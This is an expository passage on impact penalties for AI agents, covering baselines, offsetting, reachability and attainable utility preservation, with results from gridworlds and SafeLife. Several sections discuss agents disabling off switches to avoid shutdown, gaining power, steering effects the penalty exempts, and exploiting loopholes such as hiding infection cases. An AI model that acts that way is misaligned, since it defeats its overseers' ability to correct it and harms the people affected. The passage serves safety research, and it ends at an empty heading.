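Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of the null action, taking everything the agent did earlier as given. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase. After that, standing still matches the null action and adds no penalty, while putting the vase back would add a new one. The stepwise baseline also allows for people and other processes that keep adjusting to what the agent has done, whereas the inaction baseline compares the agent with a history in which nobody had anything to adjust to.

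Every measure passed both the sushi and the vase tests with this baseline. Turner and colleagues separately tested agents that planned with a perfect model instead of learning by trial and error, and found a similar pattern. Planners with the inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on its belt, and planners with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person. Planners that used attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did neither.

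The weakness of the stepwise baseline is that it resets at every step, so it can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still intact, so the comparison shows little difference. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent took the null action, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. The agent therefore receives almost no penalty for destroying the vase.

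Inaction rollouts are the usual repair. A rollout is a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from some state onward. The penalty for an action compares a rollout from the state the action produced with a rollout from the state the null action would have produced. In the version by Krakovna and colleagues, the unreachability penalty becomes

penalty = (1 − γ) Σ<sub>k</sub> γ<sup>k</sup> d(s<sub>k</sub>; b<sub>k</sub>)

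where s<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> are the states k steps into the two rollouts and γ is again a discount. Suppose d is 0 while the agent could still save the vase and 1 once it has broken. If it breaks after two steps and γ is 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.81 + 0.729 + ...) = 0.81, and the agent pays it at the moment it puts the vase on the belt.

Turner and colleagues compared their rollouts at a single later step, which is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens after it. Summing over all later steps includes those effects but gives less weight to later ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a vase that breaks after 50 steps adds only about 0.005 to the penalty. Raising γ gives distant harm more weight but makes the penalty depend on longer predictions.

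Rollouts also need an assumption about the agent's behavior, usually that it takes one action and then never acts again. Lindner and colleagues object that this misjudges any action that makes sense only as part of a series. An agent that jumps, for example, cannot plan its landing in the rollout, so the penalty treats every jump as a fall. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

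### Offsetting that designers want

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline fails to prevent some delayed harm. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. The rollout includes this outcome, so the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing would also lead to the broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized further for walking away, and closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty.

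Suppose the predicted breakage carries a 5-point penalty and closing the door takes a step that loses the agent 1 point. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 5 points if it leaves the door open and 6 if it closes it. With the inaction baseline, the agent is still penalized for the difference between a broken vase and an intact one, so closing the door loses 1 point but avoids losing 5. Closing the door is offsetting because it undoes the agent's own earlier action, and here it is what a considerate person would do.

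*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's name on the forum LessWrong) gives a more dangerous version. An agent is driving down a straight road toward a red light and a pedestrian. Once it has accelerated, doing nothing keeps the car at a constant speed. The rollout penalizes the agent for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while braking departs from the default and would probably be penalized.

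A designer therefore cannot simply forbid offsetting, because an agent should undo some of its effects but not others. It should close the door it opened on the way to the store, since opening the door was only a means of getting there. It should not break the vase after lifting it off the belt, since saving the vase was the purpose of lifting it. The stepwise baseline removes both kinds of offsetting and the inaction baseline encourages both. Neither baseline contains information about the purpose of the task.

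Vika proposes going back to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to specify that the vase should stay intact. Designers would reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for lifting it. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. The reasoning is that designers can reasonably define what counts as completing the task, even though they can't list everything an agent should leave alone.

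Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to preventing offsetting by rewarding states in which the task is complete. First, some of these states have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to stop offsetting may also be large enough to make those side effects worth causing. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward for as long as the vase stays intact has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

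The objection about the size of the reward holds because the agent keeps the vase only if the reward per step exceeds λ times the impact. Raising λ for safety can therefore bring offsetting back, and raising the reward to compensate weakens the penalty against every other side effect. The proposal removes offsetting in the vase world but adds another condition that λ has to satisfy.

Vika also describes a hybrid that needs no change to the reward. It uses the inaction baseline but restarts the comparison from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward, with rollouts at each restart to catch delayed harm. After the agent lifts the vase and collects its 50 points, the rescued vase belongs to the new baseline, so the agent has no reason to smash it. On the way to the store, no reward arrives until the end, so the agent still has a reason to close the door. However, the hybrid assumes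 that rewards are rare and come only for finishing the task. If a reward came at every step, the comparison would restart at every step, and the hybrid would become the stepwise baseline. It can also restart too soon. Suppose the agent has to block a fire exit with a ladder to reach the vase. The reward arrives while the exit is still blocked, so the blocked exit becomes part of the baseline and the agent has no incentive to move the ladder.

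Lindner and colleagues instead propose using a causal graph to work out which effects belong to the task. For a task with a definite goal state, its consequences are whatever the goal state causes. The agent would have to leave those alone and could undo anything else. The vase's survival is a consequence of taking it off the belt, so the agent may not reverse it. The open door is a cause of reaching the store, not a consequence, so the agent may close it. How to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state is still an open question, and someone has to supply the graph.

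An older objection of Yudkowsky's also applies to the causal rule. An AI that has to paint all cars pink might use pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves. Their spread is a consequence of the cars being made pink this way, so a rule that protects all consequences of the task would also protect the spread. To treat the spread differently from the owners' surprise at their pink cars, the designers have to judge which consequences are acceptable, and impact penalties were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

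Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole plan for a limited period and compares its results with those of doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it opened a minute ago, but none to reverse something it did years ago. Old changes are dangerous to undo because people have since made decisions that rely on them. The agent can still offset things it should leave alone during the period, and harm that arrives afterward still goes unpenalized. Naiff and Goel accept the first problem on the grounds that short-term offsetting may do little damage, which is plausible for a vase but less so for a patient's treatment.

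### When doing nothing is dangerous

All versions of the inaction baseline treat the null action as a harmless reference point. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road would crash at almost any moment if the agent driving it did nothing. Spilling coffee in the car is no worse than a crash, so the agent can spill it without penalty.

The form of the problem depends on the impact measure. If the measure counts only losses, the agent receives no penalty for any outcome less bad than a crash. If it also counts gains, the agent is heavily penalized for steering round each bend, because staying on the road preserves abilities that the crash would have destroyed.

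Using inaction from the start of the episode as the baseline doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving, so this baseline also ends in a crash. They suggest that experts could design a safe default policy, such as following the road, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Krakovna and colleagues add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. In the discussion beneath Vika's post, another researcher suggested training a deliberately "dumber" policy to represent normal behaviour. That would give the car a sensible default, but the training would have to teach the policy what normal driving is.

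Vika replied to a related question that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to avoid penalizing the agent for events it did not cause. The car example shows that this purpose is hard to separate from judging safety, because the agent receives no penalty for causing harm that is already in the baseline.

Armstrong noticed the same gap with two AIs that share a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. The world would have been nearly the same if only one of them had been absent, so each measures almost no impact of its own, although the two together may have a very large one.

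### Baselines in use in 2025 and 2026

The stepwise baseline is still used despite criticism. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions before it acts and compares each action with inaction at that step. The paper also repeats the usual arguments against the two older baselines.

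Work on language-model agents has mostly replaced inaction with a default that someone chooses for the situation. Overman and Bayati's method gives each state its own conservative fallback, such as deferring to a person, doing nothing, or taking the action that scores lowest on some known measure of harm. For a self-driving car, the fallback could be "stay in lane". Several overseers, which may be smaller models, score every candidate action, and the penalty is the sum of how far their scores for the action differ from their scores for the fallback.

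This deals with unsafe inaction if the designers choose the fallback well. Overman and Bayati's guarantee on the rate of violations depends on that choice, because their proof relies on showing that a large enough penalty weight always makes the agent choose the fallback. Like attainable utility preservation, their method penalizes differences in both directions, so it penalizes an action that all the overseers rate far better than the fallback, such as closing an open door, as much as one they rate far worse.

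*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats agents' actions as risks to price, lets a contract define the null action used as the baseline. For sending an email, the null action is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice, it is drafting the payment for approval. An action has a side effect if it changes a listed outside system, such as a ledger or a production database, in a way that the agent can't quickly and freely reverse. These defaults are much clearer than "the world without the agent". But an effect on anything the contract doesn't list has no price, so the designers again depend on a list being complete.

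*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares an agent's changes with what the user authorised, rather than with a counterfactual. It tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks. The agents caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks with a trap in their structure. Authorisation can distinguish wanted from unwanted offsetting, since a user who asks for a file to be moved has not asked for it to be moved back. However, the benchmark only measures behaviour, so the results don't show what agents would do if their training rewarded them for staying inside the authorised boundary as the benchmark records it.

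*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also still uses the world without the agent as a baseline. It calls an agent's performance detrimental if people would have been better off, by their own preferences, had nobody deployed it. Because this compares how good the two worlds are, not how similar they are, an agent gains nothing by undoing its own good work. The definition assumes a true reward function that represents what the designers want. That works for proving results about misaligned agents, but not for a designer who can't write that function down.

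### Whether the repairs form a series of nearest unblocked strategies

The history of baselines resembles Yudkowsky's story of the drugs. Designers repaired the penalty to remove one bad behaviour, and it passed the test that had exposed that behaviour, but a different bad behaviour turned out to score best. The inaction baseline worked almost perfectly in the sushi world, but that result did not show how an agent with the same penalty would treat a vase.

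Learning and planning agents have produced only two of these faults, interference and offsetting, and did so in environments that researchers built to elicit them. Researchers found the other faults by reasoning. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues analysed the open door example without training an agent on it, and the red light, the spilled coffee and the jump without a landing are also thought experiments. These arguments are good evidence of what a perfect optimiser of the penalty would do, but they do not show how often a trained agent would find the same plans in a larger world.

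The two failures are also less alike than heroin and cocaine. An agent that takes the sushi prevents a change, while one that returns the vase brings about a change it had earlier prevented. No search within a single environment moved from one plan to the other. The failures are alike in their cause, because each penalty rewards the agent for matching a reference state, and each reference state has features that nobody wants the agent to match.

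That common cause makes the series more manageable than a list of bans. The door, red light and vase cases all depend on whether an effect is part of the task, and a baseline that separated effects on that basis would handle all three. The car case depends on whether the default is safe. Both questions are about what people value, so Yudkowsky's third precondition, the lack of a complete specification, applies here too. The 2026 methods have people answer these questions in advance, through a fallback, a contract or a user's instructions. That is practical in an office where the possible actions are known, but much less so for an agent whose plans nobody has foreseen.

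## The choice of impact measure: which changes count

Even with the right baseline, an agent can keep its penalty low by causing harm that the impact measure scores as small. Each of the main measures allows some harm of this kind.

### One vase or a hundred

Unreachability gives every irreversible change the same maximum penalty. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent therefore receives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. This is true even with the stepwise baseline if a single action breaks all hundred.

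They tested this in the box world, a gridworld in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step takes away 1 point. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent cannot restore the earlier state exactly on either route. Both pushes therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice between them and the agent takes the shorter route.

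In the box world, the unreachability measure scored 0 under all three baselines, even with the best of eight penalty weights, the same as an agent with no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 under every baseline, because pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, and both measures penalize that loss.

The relative reachability penalty still doesn't grow in proportion to the damage. Suppose a room holds a hundred vases that the agent can break and nobody can mend. At the start, the agent can reach every combination of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase puts half of those combinations out of reach, so without discounting the impact is 0.5. Breaking a second removes half of what remains and brings the impact to 0.75. The tenth vase adds less than 0.001, and breaking all hundred brings the impact to almost 1,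 only twice the figure for one vase. If a patient took the place of one of the vases, the patient's death alone would have an impact of 0.5, less than breaking two vases.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, and perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. Attainable utility can also count the vases properly if its set of goals includes a separate one for each vase, because the losses then add up. But if no goal in the set depends on the patient, the penalty may not count the patient's death.

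Software that supervises today's language-model agents can have the same problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several runtime guards, including POLAR, which blocks an agent's tool calls when their effects are hard to reverse. A guard that checked only reversibility would stop a hospital agent from sending a routine email, which can't be unsent, but would let it recode infections in a database, because one command can change the codes back.

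Measures based on probability can also fail to separate trivial changes from catastrophic ones. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies how much control an AI adviser can take from the person it advises. It uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two situations give to the same event. The paper acknowledges that a small displacement and a catastrophic one can have the same distance. Advice that raises the chance of a late lunch by 0.1 counts as much as advice that raises the chance of a fatal overdose by 0.1. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, which takes the largest shift in the probability of any combination of readings, has the same fault.

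### Gains in ability and the off switch

Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts both gains and losses. Turner and colleagues argue that gains should count, even though an agent that becomes better at doing what people want seems to have done no damage. Their reason is that designers must remain able to correct the agent, which may involve shutting it down. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides somewhere in the factory keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. This is a gain relative to doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize it.

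They built a gridworld to test for this. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent first disables the off switch by touching it. The designers want the agent to accept shutdown, even though it can't reach its goal in two steps.

When Krakovna and colleagues ran their own penalties in this world with the inaction baseline, the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses led the agent to disable the switch, while the versions that also counted gains did not. In the baseline the agent is off and can do nothing, so an agent that is still running has lost nothing by comparison. If gains also count, everything the agent can do because it is still running adds to its penalty.

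This result has limits. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The paper has no results for the stepwise baseline, because its method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, which this one is not. The pattern also did not hold in an older test environment where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, so the finding depends partly on how the designers represent shutdown.

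Counting gains protects the switch only if the comparison also extends far enough into the future. Turner and colleagues consider a goal that gives one point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on indefinitely is worth 10 points more than shutdown. But a one-step comparison penalizes disabling the switch by only 1 point, because an agent that waits for one step could still disable it on the next. Their learning agent used this short comparison and failed the test.

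Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can hinder desirable change more than penalising losses alone. A hospital agent that trains the night staff to run a second ward raises its attainable utility for many goals, and it is penalised as much as it would be for an equal reduction. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its main job. People would want it to go ahead, but an impact penalty discourages it. Penalising gains does protect the off switch without anyone having to name it, as impact penalties are meant to do, but it does so by penalising all new abilities, including the ones people want the agent to have.

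### The chemical plant

Some harmful plans score well because the impact measure records how much changes but not what kind of change it is. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to production. It can choose among many reactions, which produce different mixtures of waste products, and the designers don't know all of them. To protect the environment, the designers subtract a penalty for the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't running.

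Suppose one reaction produces 100 units of the chemical and 10 kilograms of toxic waste, while another produces 100 units and 40 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram of byproduct, their scores are 100 − 10λ and 100 − 40λ. The toxic reaction scores higher at any positive λ, so raising the penalty never makes the agent prefer the reaction that produces oxygen. When λ is above 10, both scores are negative and the agent runs neither reaction.

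A penalty of this kind can be worse than none. If the harmless reaction produces 110 units instead of 100, an agent with no penalty chooses it. So does an agent with λ = 0.2, since the harmless reaction scores 102 and the toxic one 98. At λ = 0.5, the scores are 90 and 95, so designers who raised the weight to be more careful would cause the agent to switch to the toxic reaction and poison people. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made the general objection that adding a slightly wrong impact measure can make an objective more dangerous, and that a safety measure should not carry that risk.

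In this example, the designers could solve the problem by weighting each kind of waste by its toxicity, but they would first have to know which products the reactions release and how harmful each one is. Attainable utility can incorporate such judgements, since designers can choose goals that reflect what they value. Lindner and colleagues reply that goals covering every possible state are as easy to misspecify as the original reward.

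### Irrelevant detail and chaotic effects

Gridworlds contain only a handful of objects, all of which matter to the test, whereas most of what an action changes in the physical world doesn't matter to anyone. Krakovna lists heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules as examples, and expects an impact measure built without regard to human values to reflect mostly changes like these.

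Goals that depend on trivial details can have a large effect on an average. Suppose an attainable utility measure has 1,000 goals, of which 999 depend on the arrangement of air molecules and one on whether a hospital ward is open. Opening a window changes each of the 999 values by 1 point, for an average impact of 0.999. Closing the ward stirs the air just as much and also changes the last value by 10 points, for an average of 1.009. The penalty for closing the ward is therefore only about 1% larger than the penalty for opening a window.

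An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules wouldn't have this problem, because states that differ only in their molecules would look the same to it. Armstrong and Levinstein recommended coarse descriptions for this reason. But Krakovna points out that some things people care about, such as poisonous gas in a room, are also hard to perceive. Lindner and colleagues add that a capable AI might do better by revising its own description of the world, and the designers would no longer control how coarse that description was.

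Coarse descriptions also give little protection from chaos, in which a tiny disturbance grows until it changes large things. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of switching on a computer that does anything important. Its heat moves the air and eventually changes the weather. Its work leads people to do things at slightly different times, so they meet different people and have different children. Even a coarse description includes such changes in the weather and the population.

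Lindner and colleagues conclude that in a chaotic world, a penalty based on comparing particular outcomes tends to push an agent toward doing nothing. If the designers lower the penalty's weight until the agent acts, the penalty no longer distinguishes harmful effects from ordinary chaotic variation. How much this matters depends on which actions set off the chaos. An agent can still do most jobs if firing its weapons incurs a large penalty, but it is useless if moving does.

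In one of Filan's test cases, an AI has to keep a data centre cool, and whatever it does will change where hurricanes strike. If it runs the cooling system as usual, the storms will hit various stretches of empty land. It could instead steer them onto industrial countries, so that these countries emit less greenhouse gas and the centre becomes easier to cool. The total number of hurricanes is the same in both cases, so an impact measure can reject the attack only if it accounts for where the storms land or for the fact that the AI aimed them.

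Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities, so that effects the AI can't predict don't count. An agent then isn't penalized for the unpredictable ways its movements change next year's weather, but Yudkowsky asked whether it could also release poison without penalty as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt. Suppose a release raises the chance of illness by one in ten thousand for each of a million people, so that about a hundred of them fall ill. A measure that takes the largest change in any one person's chance of illness registers 0.0001. If the designers had thought to include the total number of illnesses as a variable, the measure would register a near-certain increase in that total.

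In the poison case the agent is careless, but Krakovna also raises the possibility that an agent would cause exempt effects on purpose. An agent can only aim at what it can predict, so to do this it must plan with better predictions than the penalty uses. If designers left the weather out of the penalty because it was too chaotic to judge, and the agent then learned to steer storms, it could use the weather to do whatever it liked without penalty. The simplest way Krakovna saw to prevent this was to limit the agent's ability to model its effects, which would also make the agent less useful.

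### When the agent outgrows the measure

A measure can also work well for years and then fail when the agent's understanding improves. Yudkowsky describes an early system that models the world as a few objects with a few causal links between them. Most of its actions seem to leave most things alone, so a penalty on the number of things affected selects plans that affect few of them. A later system understands that every action has a slight physical influence on everything within its reach. The measure then assigns every action the maximum impact, so the penalty no longer affects which one the system chooses.

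In the hospital example, the change could be abrupt. Suppose the agent can improve hand-washing, close the ward or do nothing, with proxy scores of 60, 100 and 0. The measure is the share of modelled variables that an action affects, and λ is 80. At first the agent models 100 variables. Hand-washing affects 2 of them and closure affects 60, so hand-washing scores 60 − 1.6 = 58.4, closure scores 100 − 48 = 52, and the agent chooses hand-washing. After an upgrade, it models the hospital in molecular detail and finds that either plan affects every variable. Each plan now loses 80 points, so hand-washing scores −20, closure scores 20, and the agent closes the ward.

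With λ at 110, the agent would also have chosen hand-washing before the upgrade but would have done nothing afterwards. The designers could not have predicted from tests on the earlier system which of the two failures to expect. The saturated measure fails for the same reason as unreachability in the box world, where both pushes already received the maximum penalty.

Keeping the agent's predictions crude is a poor remedy because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, an agent needs to foresee the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects. They conclude that an agent with very accurate predictions needs an equally intelligent impact measure. This weakens the original case for impact penalties, which was that "change little" would be simple to define.

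### Whether a measure can do without values

Lindner and colleagues argue that a satisfactory impact measure must distinguish good, neutral and bad effects, but they accept the size of a change as a coarse approximation of what designers want. People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

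Some researchers doubt that the problem of impact can be separated from the problem of values. When Turner asked colleagues why they were pessimistic about impact measures, Filan answered that a working measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. Getting that description would probably take the same kind of human input as teaching an AI human values, and designers who could get it could teach the values directly instead. Filan called this an impression and was not convinced that a good method was impossible.

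Matthew Graves, who writes as Vaniver, objected that splitting alignment into two parts helps only if researchers can solve one part without the other. Graves concluded from relative reachability that they couldn't here, because counting states is meaningful only after someone has used values to decide which states count as separate. The example of the vases and the patient supports this, since the formula treats them alike until someone gives them different weights. Graves still thought the research was useful for showing how the problems connect.

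Wei Dai, a computer scientist, expected impact measures to work in toy models but fail in the real world, where what counts as a bad side effect is too complicated to capture. Attainable utility preservation seemed to Dai to have the easier aim of avoiding catastrophes. Even if it succeeded, an AI that was safe only in this sense could still do a lot of lesser harm. Its owners could sensibly use it only for tasks important enough to justify the damage, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, and not for designing a better widget.

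Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought it hard for one measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe and useful all at once. In the chemical plant example, penalising the mass of waste is objective and, at moderate weights, lets the plant run, but it selects the toxic reaction. A very high weight keeps the measure objective and makes it safe, but the plant produces nothing. Weighting the waste by toxicity makes the plant both safe and useful, but the measure then depends on a judgement about harm. Shah expected this trade-off to be strong and thought that researchers working on impact measures had not yet confronted it.

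Krakovna agreed that a useful measure might have to include some values, but didn't think this mattered much, because a measure is worth having if designers can obtain it more easily than a full account of human values. As evidence, Krakovna cited a method by Shah and others that infers preferences from the way people have left their surroundings. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room, for example, suggests that people have taken care to walk around it. The method needs no further human input. Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out elsewhere that it takes the starting state as its baseline, so they would expect it to interfere with other people's changes. The method shows that some information about values is easy to obtain, but not whether that information is enough to stop a capable agent's search from finding the gaps in it.

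Krakovna's standard is more reasonable, because a measure can save designers work even if it depends on some values. Listing the toxicity of a few hundred chemicals takes much less work than listing everything people care about. But the list has to include the chemicals in the reactions that the agent discovers, and the plant's designers didn't know which chemicals those would be.

Paul Christiano doubted that size was the right thing to measure. In the disaster he thought most likely, AI systems change the world faster and faster until people lose control of events. The changes people want from AI during that period, such as new institutions and agreements on dangerous technology, may be as large as the ones they fear. An impact penalty would suit a world that had already decided against rapid change and was worried about causing it by accident, a situation Christiano thought possible but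 unlikely.

For designers who do want to restrain side effects, Christiano proposed learning the measure instead of writing it down. The AI would predict which changes a person would call problematic if asked, and avoid those. It would use the size of a change as evidence. Suppose the AI can learn which changes are big but not which are important, and 1% of big changes are important. A reasonable learner should then predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important, so designers who use its predictions carefully should do at least as well as with a separate measure of size. Christiano also thought learning had a much better record than handwritten rules.

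Yudkowsky answered that a learned measure may fail in cases unlike those it learned from. Image classifiers can perform well on ordinary pictures and still misread a pattern of static. Similarly, a planner searching for approved plans might find one that the measure misjudges, particularly once it can consider new kinds of plans. Christiano saw the same danger in the move from a weak agent with simple plans to a clever one whose plans are partly meant to look low in impact, but the two disagreed about the remedy. Yudkowsky wanted to find a simple core to low impact and understand it explicitly, so that designers would know what the system had learned before its options expanded.

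Yudkowsky suggested that even a measure too crude to penalise plans might rank their effects by size, so that people could review the largest first. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggested treating a high impact score as a signal to ask the designer. The system would then ask about a good plan with large effects instead of rejecting it, which removes much of the conflict between safety and usefulness. But reviewers have limited time. In Yudkowsky's example, ten people can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in all. They would miss a catastrophic effect that the system ranked thousandth.

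More recent work has moved from neutral measures of change toward judgements about which changes matter. In Overman and Bayati's method, for example, the designers decide which changes count when they choose the overseers.

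## Attainable utility preservation: its tests and the subagent loophole

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant to protect what people value without first working out what that is. Turner and colleagues intended it for people who expect to get the proxy reward wrong and correct it later. If a badly chosen reward sends a factory robot to the wrong place, the designers can fix the reward the next day, but that won't repair any equipment the robot has already broken. The agent should therefore keep the correct goal achievable, even though nobody has specified it. Turner and colleagues hoped that an agent that preserved its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals would usually preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too.

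### One step of the calculation

The designers first choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each goal g, the agent estimates Q<sub>g</sub>(s, a), the total discounted reward it would collect for that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as it could. It makes the same estimate for the null action, written ∅. The penalty adds up the differences, ignoring their signs:

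penalty(s, a) = Σ<sub>g</sub> |Q<sub>g</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>g</sub>(s, ∅)|

The agent then divides the penalty by a scaling term, the sum of Q<sub>g</sub>(s, ∅) over all the goals, so that doubling every auxiliary reward makes no difference. The reward it actually maximises is

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Suppose the hospital agent has three auxiliary goals: keeping the linen cupboards full, serving meals and treating patients. Task rewards are the earlier proxy scores divided by 100. The table adds a plan in which the agent takes control of the hospital's budget. The middle columns give invented values of Q for each goal, and λ is 1.

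| Action | Task reward | Linen | Meals | Patients | Penalty | Penalty / scale | AUP reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy sterilisers | 0.75 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Close the ward | 1.00 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Take over the budget | 0.99 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Hire the contractor who hides cases | 0.98 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

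The penalty makes closing the ward and taking over the budget much less attractive, although no auxiliary goal mentions either. More money would help with linen, meals and patients, so controlling the budget would make the agent better able to achieve all three goals. Hiring the contractor still scores best, because the agent could cancel the contract tomorrow and so its abilities barely change. No value of λ fixes this, since the sterilisers carry the same penalty. AUP therefore discourages loopholes that gain power or destroy options, but a small fraud may do neither.

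Turner's first account of the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, divides the effects of actions into two kinds. Some actions use up resources and so make other goals harder to reach, as filling the universe with pink cars would. Others, such as inventing a widely useful algorithm, make almost every goal easier to reach. Painting a few cars pink does little of either. Many of the worst loopholes involve seizing resources or disabling an off switch, both of which change an agent's ability to achieve most goals. A penalty on changes in ability could therefore cover countless versions of these plans without a list.

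The same post proves that an agent cannot change how well it could do at its own goal without changing how well it could do at some other goal. An action that makes the agent better able to achieve its own goal makes certain histories of actions and observations easier to bring about, so any other goal that ranks those histories highly becomes easier too. The theorem assumes that the penalty covers every goal a computer could evaluate. A practical agent's penalty covers only a short list of goals, which may not include the affected one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the change in ability is large.

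### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small gridworlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal irreversibly pushed a crate into a corner, and in another the agent could bump into a pacing person. The other three tested the off switch, offsetting and interference. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and it had at most 20 steps. The researchers scored the agent with a measure it could not see, which gave 1 point for completing the task and deducted 2 for the side effect.

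By default, the agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. It learned their values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, moving entirely at random for the first 4,000. A learning agent with no penalty pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the off switch. The learning agent with AUP failed only the off-switch test, because it compared its options just one step ahead. A planner with a perfect model used the same learned values but looked nine steps ahead, and it achieved the best outcome in all five worlds.

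As few as five random goals were enough. The researchers took this as evidence that abilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together, because if they were unrelated, finding a goal that happened to discourage side effects should have taken an enormous number of draws. But they also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The results therefore support those two design choices more than measuring goals instead of states.

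### A larger test in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much less predictable test world based on Conway's Game of Life. In this game, an empty cell on a grid comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns earn nothing, but they are fragile and often lie in the way. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that researchers use this score only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells and might remain just as careless about everything else.

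AUP needed changes to work in SafeLife, which has billions of states, while the gridworlds had dozens. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single auxiliary reward. Their agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could attain after each action. The researchers then froze the second network and trained the agent on the penalised reward for the remaining steps, gradually raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. A comparison agent learned with the same algorithm but no penalty.

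| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns among a few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A single meaningless goal reduced side effects surprisingly well, but the benefit varied a good deal. When the researchers repeated the first task to compare settings, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. With λ at 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

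They also tried a crude penalty that roughly counted the cells that differed from the start. It did better than AUP on side effects in the second and third tasks, where little changed on its own and the count was close to the hidden test score. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage was clearest in this changing world, which is also more realistic.

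Neither set of tests gave the agent many ways to game the penalty. In the gridworlds, the known tricks were the ones the researchers had built in. SafeLife offers many ways to do damage, but the agent gains only a shorter route by wrecking green patterns, so the test measures what Wainwright and Eckersley call recklessness. Learning to avoid those patterns doesn't show that an agent would leave a profitable loophole alone. The agent also couldn't realistically build a helper. The Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid, but structures that do so are fragile and very unlikely to arise by chance.

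### Impact penalties on agents in 2025 and 2026

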